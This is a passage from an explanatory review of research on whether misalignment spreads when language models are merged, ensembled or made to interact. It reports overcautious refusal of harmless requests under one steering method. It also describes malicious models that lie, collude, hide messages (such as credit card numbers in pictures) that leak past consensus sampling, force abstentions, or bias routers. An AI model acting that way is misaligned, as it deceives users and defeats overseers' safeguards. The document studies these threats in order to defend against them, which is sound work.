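With subject data only, both merges were less safe than any of their parents. The same happened with Mistral and MAmmoTH alone, where the merges scored 61.6% and 60.6%, but not with Llama and OpenBioLLM, whose merges scored about 80%, or 0.64 on the common scale.

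A task vector is the full difference between the specialist's weights and the base model's. MAmmoTH's includes both its skill at science and its weaker refusals, and λ scales the two together. If a search checks only science answers, safety has no effect on which λ it selects. The search can also produce models outside the range between the parents, because the λs need not add up to 1 and the pruning rules also change the vectors. Too large a λ can badly damage a model. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025), raising λ from 1.1 to 2.0 reduced a score for following instructions from 75.4% to 10.3%.

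When the search ignored safety, the three-parent TIES merge it found was less safe than the grid-search merge and also worse at reasoning, scoring 56.2% and 73.2% on two reasoning tests against 59.2% and 74.8%. Adding safety data raised the TIES merge's reasoning scores to 59.6% and 75.2%, and Hammoud and colleagues suggest that the extra data made the search more stable. Safety also depended on the quality of the subject data. The specialist models had written the questions themselves, and when the team used real exam questions for the Llama pair instead, the merge's safety rose from 79.8% to 89.7% without any safety data.

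LM-Cocktail, another automatic method, uses positive weights that add up to 1, which keeps the merged model between its parents. With subject data only, its three-parent merge scored 62.3%, slightly below MAmmoTH. The constraint on the weights limited the damage here but did not quite prevent it.

Hammoud's team also found a merged model in public use that was less safe than any of the seven models it was made from. Someone had merged them with DARE and uploaded the result to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where it had more than 3,000 downloads by June 2024. The seven parents scored between 61.8% and 93.0% on safety, with an average of 77.5%, while the merged model scored 53.0%. Like the students that lost refusals in ordinary distillation, the merged model lost safety that its parents had, so the result is better evidence that careless merging damages safety than that misalignment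 passes from one parent to another.

### Averages that keep safety

Choosing a merged model by its task performance doesn't always reduce safety. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on ordinary tasks, which made most of them less safe. The largest loss of safety came from training Llama-3-8B on conversations between doctors and patients. They then averaged each fine-tuned model with its original, and they too chose the weights for the average by task performance.

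| Model | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Position | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00% | 1 | 1.22% | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 30.06% | 0 | 38.85% | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.32% | 0.99 | 4.06% | 0.92 |
| DARE | 5.61% | 0.81 | 23.41% | 0.41 |
| SLERP | 5.76% | 0.81 | 24.26% | 0.39 |

All three merges did slightly better at the medical task than the fine-tuned model, so the plain average recovered nearly all the lost safety without reducing medical performance. The gap between the plain average and SLERP probably arose because the validation test selected a larger share of the fine-tuned model for SLERP. SLERP's arc is a less likely cause, since the two models are so close in weight space that the arc and the straight line nearly coincide. Other recoveries were smaller. When the fine-tuning task was reasoning, the plain average's position on HEx-PHI was 0.54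 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Farn's merges had fewer ways to go wrong than Hammoud's. Each combined only two models, one of which was trained directly from the other, and the mixing weights always added up to 1.

Merging a harmless skill into a safe model can also leave safety intact, depending on the base model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a maths task vector to three chat models at five strengths and sent each merged model 400 plain harmful requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed. Harmful answers fell from 19.5% to around 10% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17.0% to under 9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the researchers attributed most of this apparent improvement to how requests for copyrighted text were scored. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 48.3% before merging to 65% with the maths vector at a strength of 0.6. Each task vector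 came from separate maths training on its own base model, so merging alone doesn't explain the contrast. Still, a developer can't assume that a harmless vector is safe to add to every model.

Developers may also merge models trained for different virtues. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared merging separate models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with training one model on all the data. Merging generally balanced the three aims better. The paper's own merging method beat data mixing by 2% to 5% and earlier merging methods by 1% to 3%. These results show that harmlessness can survive a merge alongside other aims, but they aren't direct evidence of whether misalignment spreads, because none of the original models was malicious.

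### Averaging with an uncensored model

A test of misalignment itself needs one clearly bad parent and known weights. Ma's team met both conditions by adding a second kind of task vector, taken from uncensored copies of the same three chat models. The makers of these copies had removed the internal direction associated with refusal. Plain addition at a strength of 1 gives the uncensored copy, so each series covers the full range from one parent to the other.

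As the strength increased in steps of 0.2, Qwen's share of harmful answers rose from 19.5% to 26.8%, 32.5%, 46.0%, 58.0% and 60.3%. Llama's rose from 17.0% to 18.2%, 24.7%, 30.7%, 38.0% and 53.0%. At every intermediate strength, Llama's merges were safer than their proportions would predict, by about 0.2 on the common scale. Qwen's merges were close to neutral when the uncensored copy's share was small and somewhat less safe when it was large. With 400 requests, sampling error can move a position by 0.1 or more, so only Llama's difference from neutral is clear.

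The choice of uncensored model also matters. Ma's team merged two others into Qwen at a strength of 0.6, where the neutral position is 0.4. The first, made by fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 63% of requests, and its merge did so for 47%, a position of 0.37. The second gave harmful answers to 68% and its merge to 62%, a position of 0.12, so this model did have a disproportionate effect. The base model, merging rule and test were the same in all these cases, so the difference must lie in how the donor's weights had changed.

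### Averaging with an emergently misaligned model

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested models that volunteer bad advice, which uncensored models don't necessarily do. They used Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which stores weight changes in an adapter. Zhou and Rodolà averaged the misaligned adapters with adapters from harmless training, scaling each harmless adapter to the same size as the misaligned one. They then asked the merged models general questions and recorded how much of the original misalignment rate remained.

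For the models trained on bad medical advice, a 10% share of the harmless adapter left 78% of the misalignment in Qwen and 77% in Llama. A 30% share left 37% in Qwen and 19% in Llama, and equal weights left only about 1% in either model. The original chat models scored 0% on this test. If the harmless parents did too, an equal average has a position of 0.99, which favours alignment almost as strongly as possible.

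However, little of this improvement was specific to the harmless adapter, since random numbers of the same size diluted the misalignment about as well. At a 25% share, a random adapter left 38% of the misalignment in the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, compared with 51% for the harmless adapter. Both parent models are built on the same safety-trained model, and weakening the misaligned change brings back that model's behaviour.

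This is some evidence for the threshold that might explain why the aligned teacher did better in Askin's distillation experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams used, the misaligned adapter kept 45% of its broad misalignment at 80% strength and none at 40%. If distillation moves weights along a similar path, a student that kept a fifth of the misaligning change would look fully aligned.

The result depended heavily on what the two parents had in common. When Zhou and Rodolà averaged a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on bad financial advice, the merged model kept between 83% and 96% of the broad misalignment at every mixture they tried. Both parents had acquired the same general misbehaviour despite their different training data, so averaging diluted it little.

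Misalignment on questions close to the training data persisted at higher shares of the harmless adapter than misalignment on general questions. In the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, when the harmless adapter had a 40% share, 10% of the misalignment remained on general questions and 37% on medical ones. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 28 comparisons and was never significant in the opposite direction. Dubiński's mixtures of good and bad data left similar misalignment, so with merging, as with mixing data, a developer who tests only general questions may miss harm that appears in one field. However, both kinds of misalignment had almost disappeared once the adapters had equal weights.

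TIES, a merging method that practitioners use to protect skills, removed much more misalignment than plain averaging. When the harmless adapter made up 10% of the merge, TIES left 48% of the broad misalignment in Qwen, while plain averaging left 85%. In Ma's experiments, the choice among four merging rules made almost no difference, probably because each merge added only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicts to resolve.

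### Between a base model and its chat version

Hu's team averaged each pretrained model with its developer's chat version. They measured safety with ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech, where higher scores are better. The pretrained Gemma-3-12B scored 43.2 and its chat version 86.4. Giving the pretrained model a 10% share cut the score to 58.2, a position of 0.35 on a scale from the pretrained model's score (0) to the chat version's (1). With equal shares, the score was 43.3, a position of 0.00. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 10% share cut the score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3.

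On this test, alignment vanished almost as soon as the average moved away from the chat model. Other effects of post-training faded more gradually. Gemma's score for following instructions was 77.1% in the chat version, 76.2% with a 10% share of the pretrained model, and 47.5% at equal weights, almost exactly midway between the two original models' scores.

Part of the sudden drop may come from the test. Gemma's ToxiGen score was exactly 43.2 for the pretrained model and the next three mixtures, which would happen if these models gave the same answer to every item. In that case, the score shows whether a model can do the task at all, not how hateful its own writing would be. Hu and colleagues also tested the models' hazardous knowledge, and those scores barely changed along the path, but this test measures what a model knows, not whether it will help someone misuse it. They didn't count how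 often the merged models refused harmful requests, which would be the natural comparison with the other studies.

### Smooth or abrupt

The table shows the merges with known weights on the common scale. Zhou and Rodolà's rows are for bad medical advice, with the harmless parent's misalignment rate assumed to be 0%.

| Less safe parent | Study | 20% share | 40% share | 60% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
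| Neutral position | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Uncensored Qwen2.5-7B | Ma and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Uncensored Llama-3.1-8B | Ma and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Misaligned Qwen2.5-14B | Zhou and Rodolà | not given | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Misaligned Llama-3.1-8B | Zhou and Rodolà | not given | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Pretrained Gemma-3-12B | Hu and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
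| Pretrained Qwen2.5-7B | Hu and colleagues | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.08 |

Refusal rates change fairly smoothly between a chat model and its uncensored copy. Farn and colleagues also found smooth curves when they averaged fine-tuned models with their originals. The response to any single request may switch abruptly from refusal to compliance, but different requests switch at different points, so the average over hundreds of them changes gradually. Emergent misalignment fades faster, mostly as the misaligned model's share falls from about 90% to 60%. Only the averages with pretrained models show an abrupt change, and the test used for them is the most doubtful.

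The results also differ in whether alignment or misalignment survives averaging, and the order of training explains much of this difference. The misaligned models were trained on bad medical advice last, and their misalignment disappears when the weights from that training are diluted. For Gemma and Qwen, the last step was chat training, so diluting it removes the safety score instead. Averaging seems to weaken whatever the latest training added, good or bad, and to return the model to what it was before. In data mixing, the latest data tended to have the most influence because the latest training was at full strength.

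This explanation doesn't fit every result. Uncensored Qwen's weakened refusals were also a late change, yet they faded no faster than neutral. Mistral fits it worst. When merged with its own maths version at a strength of 0.4, it had a position of 0.19, compared with a neutral position of 0.6, so a recent loss of safety persisted more than its share would predict. Ma's team thinks that any merge can erode a model's alignment if it is weak to begin with, which would be one sign of shallow safety training. A cleaner test, which none of these studies tried, would be to take a pretrained model with no safety training, make it safer with a brief, narrow fine-tuning like Del Pinal's, and average it with its original. If the order of training is what matters, most of the new safety should be gone at equal weights, as the misalignment was in Zhou and Rodolà's models.

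### Merging with safety in mind

Developers can also steer a merge towards the safer parent. The simplest way is to make safety one of the search's objectives, as Hammoud's team did. They had an uncensored model write unsafe questions, put these to all the parents, and used one parent's refusal to each question as the search's target. For Llama and OpenBioLLM, this raised the TIES merge to 96.0% safe, a position of 0.96, with biology accuracy within half a point of the grid-search merge. For Mistral and MAmmoTH, the merge reached only 78.1% safe, a position of 0.50. The method also needs at least one parent that refuses.

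*SafeMERGE* (2025) restores a model's safety after harmless fine-tuning by blending in a safe model at selected layers only. It reports a better balance of safety and skill than other defences on four language models. The method requires a separate safe model, but developers can train one with a small amount of public safety data and reuse it for several tasks.

Ma's team proposed a method that compares a chat model with an uncensored copy to find the directions in which their weights differ, then removes any part of a new task vector that lies along those directions. Only about 0.1% of the squared length of maths and coding vectors lies along them, so the method barely changes these vectors. At a strength of 0.6, it cut harmful answers from 46.0% to 18.2% in the uncensored Qwen merge and from 30.7% to 18.0% in the Llama merge, about the level of the original chat models, while Qwen's maths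 score stayed at 80%. In the same Qwen test, the *SafeMERGE* approach of leaving out whole layers did equally well, with 16.5% harmful answers.

The method's success depends heavily on how the donor model was uncensored. In those tests, the vector to be cleaned came from the same recipe that the team had used to find the directions, so 99% of it lay along them. For a donor from a different recipe, the share was 32%, and the method only reduced the merged model's harmful answers from 62% to 42%. For a donor uncensored by fine-tuning, the share was 0.1%, the same as for a maths vector, and harmful answers only fell from 47% to 45%. This check can therefore fail to distinguish an unsafe task vector from one for a harmless skill. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that putting harmful requests to the donor before merging is the more sensitive test.

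## Pooling the outputs of several models

An ensemble, unlike a merge, combines only the models' outputs, so a developer can adjust how it works without changing any weights. The pooling rule, the formula that turns several outputs into one, largely determines which model the ensemble resembles. Depending on the rule, an ensemble of the same three models can be as dangerous as the worst of them or as safe as the best.

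### One harmful answer under four rules

Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, and three models assign probabilities of 0.30, 0.001 and 0.001 to a particular harmful answer. The first model is the misaligned parent, and the other two are aligned. The misaligned model makes up a third of the ensemble, so the neutral position is 0.67.

| Pooling rule | Result for the harmful answer | Position |
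|---|---|---|
| Show all three answers and count any harmful one | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the two smallest | 0.001 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the scoring effect occurs within a single reply, because one harmful answer among the three is enough for failure. The chance of failure is 1 − 0.70 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.30, so the two safe models give no protection.

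The plain average has the same effect as picking one of the models at random for each request, so it dilutes the harmful answer in proportion to the number of models. A developer would need 33 safe models alongside the misaligned one to bring the probability of that answer down to 0.01.

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together, so one very low value pulls it down sharply. Developers usually compute it by averaging logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. With only two possible answers, this is the same as averaging the models' log-odds, log[p ÷ (1 − p)], and the more certain model has more influence. In the example, the safe models give the harmful answer almost no probability, while the misaligned model favours it only some of the time.

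Neither of the last two rules inherently favors good answers. If one safe model gave a warning a probability of 0.30 and two misaligned models each gave it 0.001, these rules would cut its probability to 0.007 or 0.001. Under the geometric mean, even one misaligned model can nearly veto an answer. If two safe models each give a warning a probability of 0.9 and a misaligned model gives it 0.001, the plain average is 0.60 but the geometric mean is 0.09.

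The figures for the last two rules are before rescaling. Geometric means over all possible answers add up to less than 1, so the system has to scale them up by a factor that depends on how closely the models agree on the other answers. If the only alternative is a refusal, and the three models assign it probabilities of 0.70, 0.999 and 0.999, the harmful answer ends up at 0.0075, only slightly higher than before rescaling. If the models spread their probability over thousands of different wordings, the factor can be very large.

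### Consensus sampling

The fourth rule is the core of an algorithm that Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) describe in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They were concerned with harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture or a well-disguised security flaw in a long program. Their idea is that an answer is more likely to be safe if several models could have written it. The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm then works as follows:

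1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Work out the probability that each of the k models gives to that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability (mean of the s smallest) ÷ (mean of all k).
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

In the example, with s = 2, a model proposes the harmful answer about 10% of the time, and the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.001 ÷ 0.1007, or about 1%. If the models give an answer probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.225 ÷ 0.25, or 90%.

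The safety guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. In one round, the chance of delivering a given answer is the chance that a model proposes it times the chance of acceptance. The mean of all k probabilities cancels, which leaves the mean of the s smallest. Added up over any set of unsafe answers, these means cannot exceed the average risk of any fixed group of s models, including the safest s. Repeating the round multiplies the chance by at most R, so

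chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

If each safe model has a total risk of 0.001 and R is 5, the ensemble's risk is at most 0.005, however malicious the third model is. This bound holds for every possible set of answers, so nobody has to define which answers are unsafe. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the untrusted models can influence the output only as much as someone who picks one of R answers drawn from the safe models or gives no answer.

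The algorithm can do this because it is allowed to abstain, and it abstains less often when the models' outputs overlap more. For each possible answer, take the mean of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, and let Z be the sum of these means. Each round accepts an answer with probability Z, so the algorithm abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Suppose that two of three models are safe, and that their overlap (the sum over all answers of the smaller of their two probabilities) is 0.2. Then Z is at least 0.1, and the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ. Guaranteeing that this chance is below 10% takes 22 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 22 times the risk of the safe models.

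Two careful models may write equally good essays on a subject but almost never write the same one. Z might then be 0.01 or far less. A system that had to answer anyway would divide every probability by Z. With Z at 0.01, the harmful answer's probability would rise from 0.001 to 0.10, no better than under the plain average. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, even when their developers used the same methods. They expect the algorithm to work much better for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs, such as chemical formulas. They also suggest having large models write short hints for a small, trusted model, which would then write every answer.

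The algorithm fails in one of two ways if too few models are safe. Suppose a developer sets s to 2, but two of the three models are misaligned and the harmful answer has probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.001. The mean of the two smallest is about 0.15, so the guarantee offers little protection because one of the two models it relies on is misaligned. Setting s to 1 restores safety, since the one safe model's probability of 0.001 caps the harmful answer. But any hostile model can then force the system to abstain by giving every safe answer a probability of zero. Guaranteeing both safety and regular answers requires a majority of safe models with enough overlap.

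Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures. Two sources sampled normally from the image generator Janus-Pro-7B, and a third used the same generator but hid an invented 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would deliver a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling delivered none over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of tampered pictures could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the tampering source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it stand out.

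### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor called reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. When all R rounds end in rejection, the algorithm makes a shortlist of the rejected answers that had the highest acceptance probabilities. For each answer on the shortlist, it ignores the s smallest probabilities that the models gave it and adds up the rest. It then delivers the answer with the largest sum. With three models and s = 2, that sum is the highest of the three probabilities. If the harmful answer from the example makes the shortlist, its sum of 0.30 will beat any harmless answer that every model rates below 0.30.

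The new risk bound has an extra term:

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × chance that the forced choice is unsafe

The proof treats the extra term as negligible for large R, which is reasonable only if the models overlap well. With Z at 0.001 and 22 rounds, the system would make a forced choice 98% of the time, and the bound would be of little use for judging safety.

The team compared the two versions in simulations, using artificial distributions based on the outputs of small Qwen models. The team reported how often the system gave an answer written by a safe model and how often it abstained. In the remaining cases, an unsafe model must have written the answer.

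| Simulation | Version | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Original | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Safe majority | Reliable | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The paper describes the result as a fivefold increase in safety, but its "safe rate" counts every abstention as a failure. Per question asked, the reliable version delivered about twice as many answers from unsafe models as the original version. Per answer delivered, it did better: 17% came from unsafe models, compared with 28% for the original, when safe models were in the majority, and 32% compared with 91% under collusion. Which comparison matters depends on whether abstaining is acceptable. The original version's high figures don't contradict its guarantee, which limits unsafe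 answers regardless of which model wrote them. An unsafe model can write an answer that a safe model would also have given, and the simulations did not assess the content of the answers.

### Averaging with a small clean model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the geometric mean on real models in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*. They wanted to know whether a developer could train a small model on carefully checked data and use it to clean up a large one trained on unchecked data. They fine-tuned large models on planted text, which was code that stood in for copyrighted work, mildly insulting replies, or made-up personal data. They then paired each large model with a smaller, untouched model from the same family and averaged the two models' logits at every token. The table gives an exact-match score, which counts generated tokens identical to the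 planted text. At equal weights, the neutral position is 0.5.

| Planted text and untrusted model | Untrusted model | Equal mix | Clean model | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, CodeLlama 13B | 28.8 | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Code, StarCoder 15.5B | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Insults, Llama 2 13B | 62.9 | 26.8 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Insults, Pythia 2.8B | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Personal data, Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0.04 |

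Copying of long passages fell more than these scores indicate. With CodeLlama, the number of answers that contained four copied tokens in a row fell by 81%, and the number with eight in a row fell by 96%. The mixture reproduces a long passage only if it picks the memorised token every time. Coding ability fell modestly. The share of problems solved on the first attempt dropped from 34.5% to 32.1% for CodeLlama and from 30.5% to 27.0% for StarCoder.

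Weighting the models equally hardly reduced the leaks of personal data, which fell sharply only when the clean model had a weight of 70% or more. The log-odds calculation suggests that this is because a model that has memorised a phone number gives each correct digit a probability close to 1, while a clean model favours no particular digit. The first model therefore largely determines the combined output. The same would apply if a misaligned model gave a harmful answer a very high probability and its safe partner did not strongly favour any answer.

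These experiments measure memorisation, not misalignment. Even the insults were fixed replies to particular prompts, and nobody tested whether the models had become hostile in general. A geometric mean might work better or worse against a broad tendency to give bad advice, which can be worded in many ways.

Li and colleagues also tried having the untrusted Llama 2 write the first two tokens of an answer and the clean model write the rest. This removed more than 99% of the eight-token copies. Scores on standard tests stayed close to the untrusted model's, though multiple-choice questions need hardly any text beyond those two tokens. The clean model is therefore most useful after the opening for preventing copies of memorised text, but at the opening for refusals, because a model's first few words often determine whether it complies.

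### A safe model that starts the answer

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make use of this in a method called ALIGNBEAM. It pairs a specialist that seldom refuses harmful requests with a small safe model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which helps to write only the first few tokens. The two models usually split text into different tokens, so the method takes the safe model's 50 most likely next tokens, turns them into text and looks up the matching tokens in the specialist's vocabulary. It then scores each one by a weighted average:

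α × safe model's probability + (1 − α) × specialist's probability

With α at 0.5, the method keeps three possible openings and extends each to six tokens. The specialist finishes all three answers alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

Even with equal weights, the safe model can determine the output more than half the time, because after the first token the method always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. If the safe model gives the start of a refusal a probability of 0.9, that token scores at least 0.45, and a specialist that divides its probability among several openings can rarely match it. The method also chooses only from the safe model's top 50 tokens.

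Chawla and colleagues tested three specialist models (in medicine, finance and maths) and two general base models. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set of stock phrases. The average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on the standard part of HarmBench. The medical specialist's rate rose from 16.8% to 78.4% on HarmBench. In a faster setting with a single opening, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on both a maths test and a medical test.

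The safe model's alignment accounted for only part of this gain. When the team replaced the safe model with a version that had no safety training, the Llama-3.1-8B base model still refused about 25% to 52% of harmful requests, depending on the test, compared with 8% to 18% without the method. The aligned version added roughly another 25 points. Forcing every answer to start with a fixed opening produced 97.7% refusals on AdvBench, about the same as the full method's 94.4%. Much of the effect seems to depend on controlling the first words of the answer, by whatever means.

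The specialist also took on the safe model's excessive caution. Llama-3.1-8B refused 26% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 10%, and 22.3% in another, up from 11.0%. Changing α had little effect on these rates. On WildJailbreak, a set of elaborate prompts designed to get around safety training, the method raised the average refusal rate only from 19.5% to 21.0%. The maths specialist sometimes opened with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer, so the team had to extend the mixing to 20 tokens.

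Chawla and colleagues tested ALIGNBEAM only with aligned guides. They warn that a misaligned guide could steer a model towards harm, and nothing in the formula would prevent this, because the guide has the same influence over the opening whatever its values are.

### One malicious model among six

*Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining models when the misaligned one is outnumbered. The researchers added one malicious model to five specialists fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B. They made it malicious either by training it or by altering it at the time of use. One test was CocoNot, which checks whether a model declines requests it should not fulfil.

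With averaged logits, the five specialists scored 0.499, and adding a malicious model lowered this to 0.483 or 0.454, depending on how the team had trained it. On SafetyBench, another safety test, the score rose in both cases. Merging the weights with DARE and TIES was about as robust. Routing, which sends each request to a single model, did far worse. One router's CocoNot score fell from 0.613 to between 0.168 and 0.302. Using all six models equally often should have lowered the score by only about a sixth, so the router must have sent the malicious model much more than its share of these requests.

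A router picks one model instead of averaging the outputs, so in the three-model example its result is either 0.30 or 0.001, depending on which model it picks. Some routers have little information to base that choice on. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt-based router, in which a language model chooses from descriptions written by the people who contributed the models. Someone who contributes a malicious model can describe it as a good one.

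Yang and colleagues had more success with an outside supervisor. A reward model or a language model acting as a judge scored the candidates' first answers, and the system left out the lowest scorers. With a judge, one router's CocoNot score recovered from 0.368 to 0.575, slightly above its original 0.568. This works only if the judge can recognise the misbehaviour, so it doesn't address the cases that consensus sampling was meant for.

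### What agreement misses

Every rule that relies on agreement assumes that the models fail independently. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* that a larger ensemble can compensate for weaker safety training in each member. A majority vote could do this. If three models each fail independently on 10% of harmful requests, at least two of them fail, and so the vote fails, on only 2.8%. If they all fail on the same requests, the vote fails on 10%, and adding more models with the same failures doesn't lower that rate.

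Kalai and colleagues expect their algorithm to stop backdoors better than jailbreaks, because someone would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreak prompts already work on many models from different developers. Even backdoors may not be independent across models, since developers who collect training text from the same web pages could pick up the same poisoned documents.

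Shared mistakes also occur without an attacker. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies medical questions on which every model in a group agrees on a wrong answer. When the researchers presented counter-evidence, the groups abandoned a wrong consensus 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and a correct one 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. A group abandoning its answer is therefore a useful warning sign, but the groups kept most of their wrong answers.

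Choosing models that differ from one another as much as possible can bring more misaligned models into the group. *You're Hired* (2026) added misaligned models to a pool of ten and compared methods for selecting a team of four. Methods that selected for diversity alone were particularly likely to include misaligned models, since a model that gives bad answers differs from the rest. Removing the less capable candidates first reduced the problem, but the misaligned models came from Yang's experiments, where many had been trained to give wrong answers. A misaligned model that did well on ordinary tests would pass such a filter.

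Pooling also checks each output separately. A fraudster could ask separately for a company description, an invoice template and a polite payment reminder, and every model in the ensemble could reasonably approve each one. Kalai and colleagues state that their definition of safety leaves out harm that arises over several interactions. A hidden message can also leak out over repeated uses. Each use of consensus sampling can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits of it, which is 2 bits when R is 3. The credit card numbers in the picture test took 67 bits each, so at that rate a malicious model would need at least 34 uses to pass one on, which is not many for a busy system.

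The same arithmetic that provides safety also reduces usefulness. Suppose the answer with probabilities of 0.30, 0.001 and 0.001 is the correct solution to a hard problem, which only the most capable of the three models can find. The geometric mean and consensus sampling would suppress it just as they would suppress a harmful answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that systems that combined many small models, mostly by looser methods, solved over 15% of the problems on which every individual model had failed. A strict consensus rule would reject most such answers.

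Giving a small safe model more influence involves a similar trade-off. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), which guides a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a model less than a tenth of its size, reports that answers become safer but less useful as the small model's influence grows. To manage this, the method switches between mixing rules during an answer instead of fixing one in advance.

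## Models that talk to each other or inherit each other's work

In an ensemble, a fixed formula sets how much each model counts. Agents that work together have no such formula and influence one another only through each agent's context, the text that agent processes when it answers.

A bad agent can harm a group of agents in two ways. It can spoil the shared work while the other agents keep behaving well, or it can make them behave badly too. Misalignment spreads only in the second case, but many studies measure the group's overall result, which reflects both kinds of harm.

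### One benevolent and one malicious opponent

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had four language models play more than 3,500 three-player games. Each game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt, and lasted five rounds. In each round, the players exchanged one short message and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent or defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 point each. If only one of the two defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator earned 0.

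The players in a game ran on the same model and differed in their system prompts. The ordinary player's prompt described it as a competitive game player and included little else. The benevolent player's prompt added that it valued honesty and the well-being of others. The malicious player's prompt instructed it to win by any means, including lying.

The IBM team gave the ordinary player yes-or-no questionnaires on 12 traits before and after each game. A trait's score is the share of answers that fit the trait, from 0 to 1. In some games all three players were ordinary, and in others the ordinary player met one benevolent and one malicious opponent. The table shows how much the ordinary player's scores changed during the game. The four antisocial traits are Machiavellianism, psychopathy, a belief that the ends justify the means, and willingness to manipulate people.

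| Model | Machiavellianism, ordinary opponents | Machiavellianism, mixed opponents | Four antisocial traits, ordinary opponents | Four antisocial traits, mixed opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.14 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

The two special opponents did not cancel out in Llama and DeepSeek, as one might expect them to if good and bad influence were equally strong. Llama's agreeableness also fell by 0.32 in the mixed games, compared with 0.17 among ordinary players. In the other two models, the choice of opponents made almost no difference.

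However, DeepSeek's benevolent player had a similar questionnaire profile to its ordinary player before play, while the malicious player's was very different. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary player starts with a Machiavellianism score of 0.2, its benevolent opponent has 0.1 and its malicious opponent has 0.9. If each opponent moves the player's score a fifth of the way towards its own, the benevolent one lowers it by 0.02 and the malicious one raises it by 0.14, although both have the same proportional effect. A player that already behaves well has little room to improve, so a fair comparison would need a player that starts midway between its opponents.

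The rules also favoured the malicious player. In all three games, the highest total score wins the match, but a player can't outscore an opponent in any round by cooperating and never falls behind in a round by defecting. One version of the prisoner's dilemma also included a rule that the lowest scorer would be shut down. Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial even when nobody in the game was malicious, which suggests that competition contributed to the change.

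The scores are also self-reports. The player answers the questionnaire with the whole game in its context, and a model that has just read five rounds of betrayal may agree with cynical statements without treating its next user any worse. No game had only benevolent or only malicious opponents, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. The published score changes cover only the ordinary player, so they don't show whether the malicious player became less malicious.

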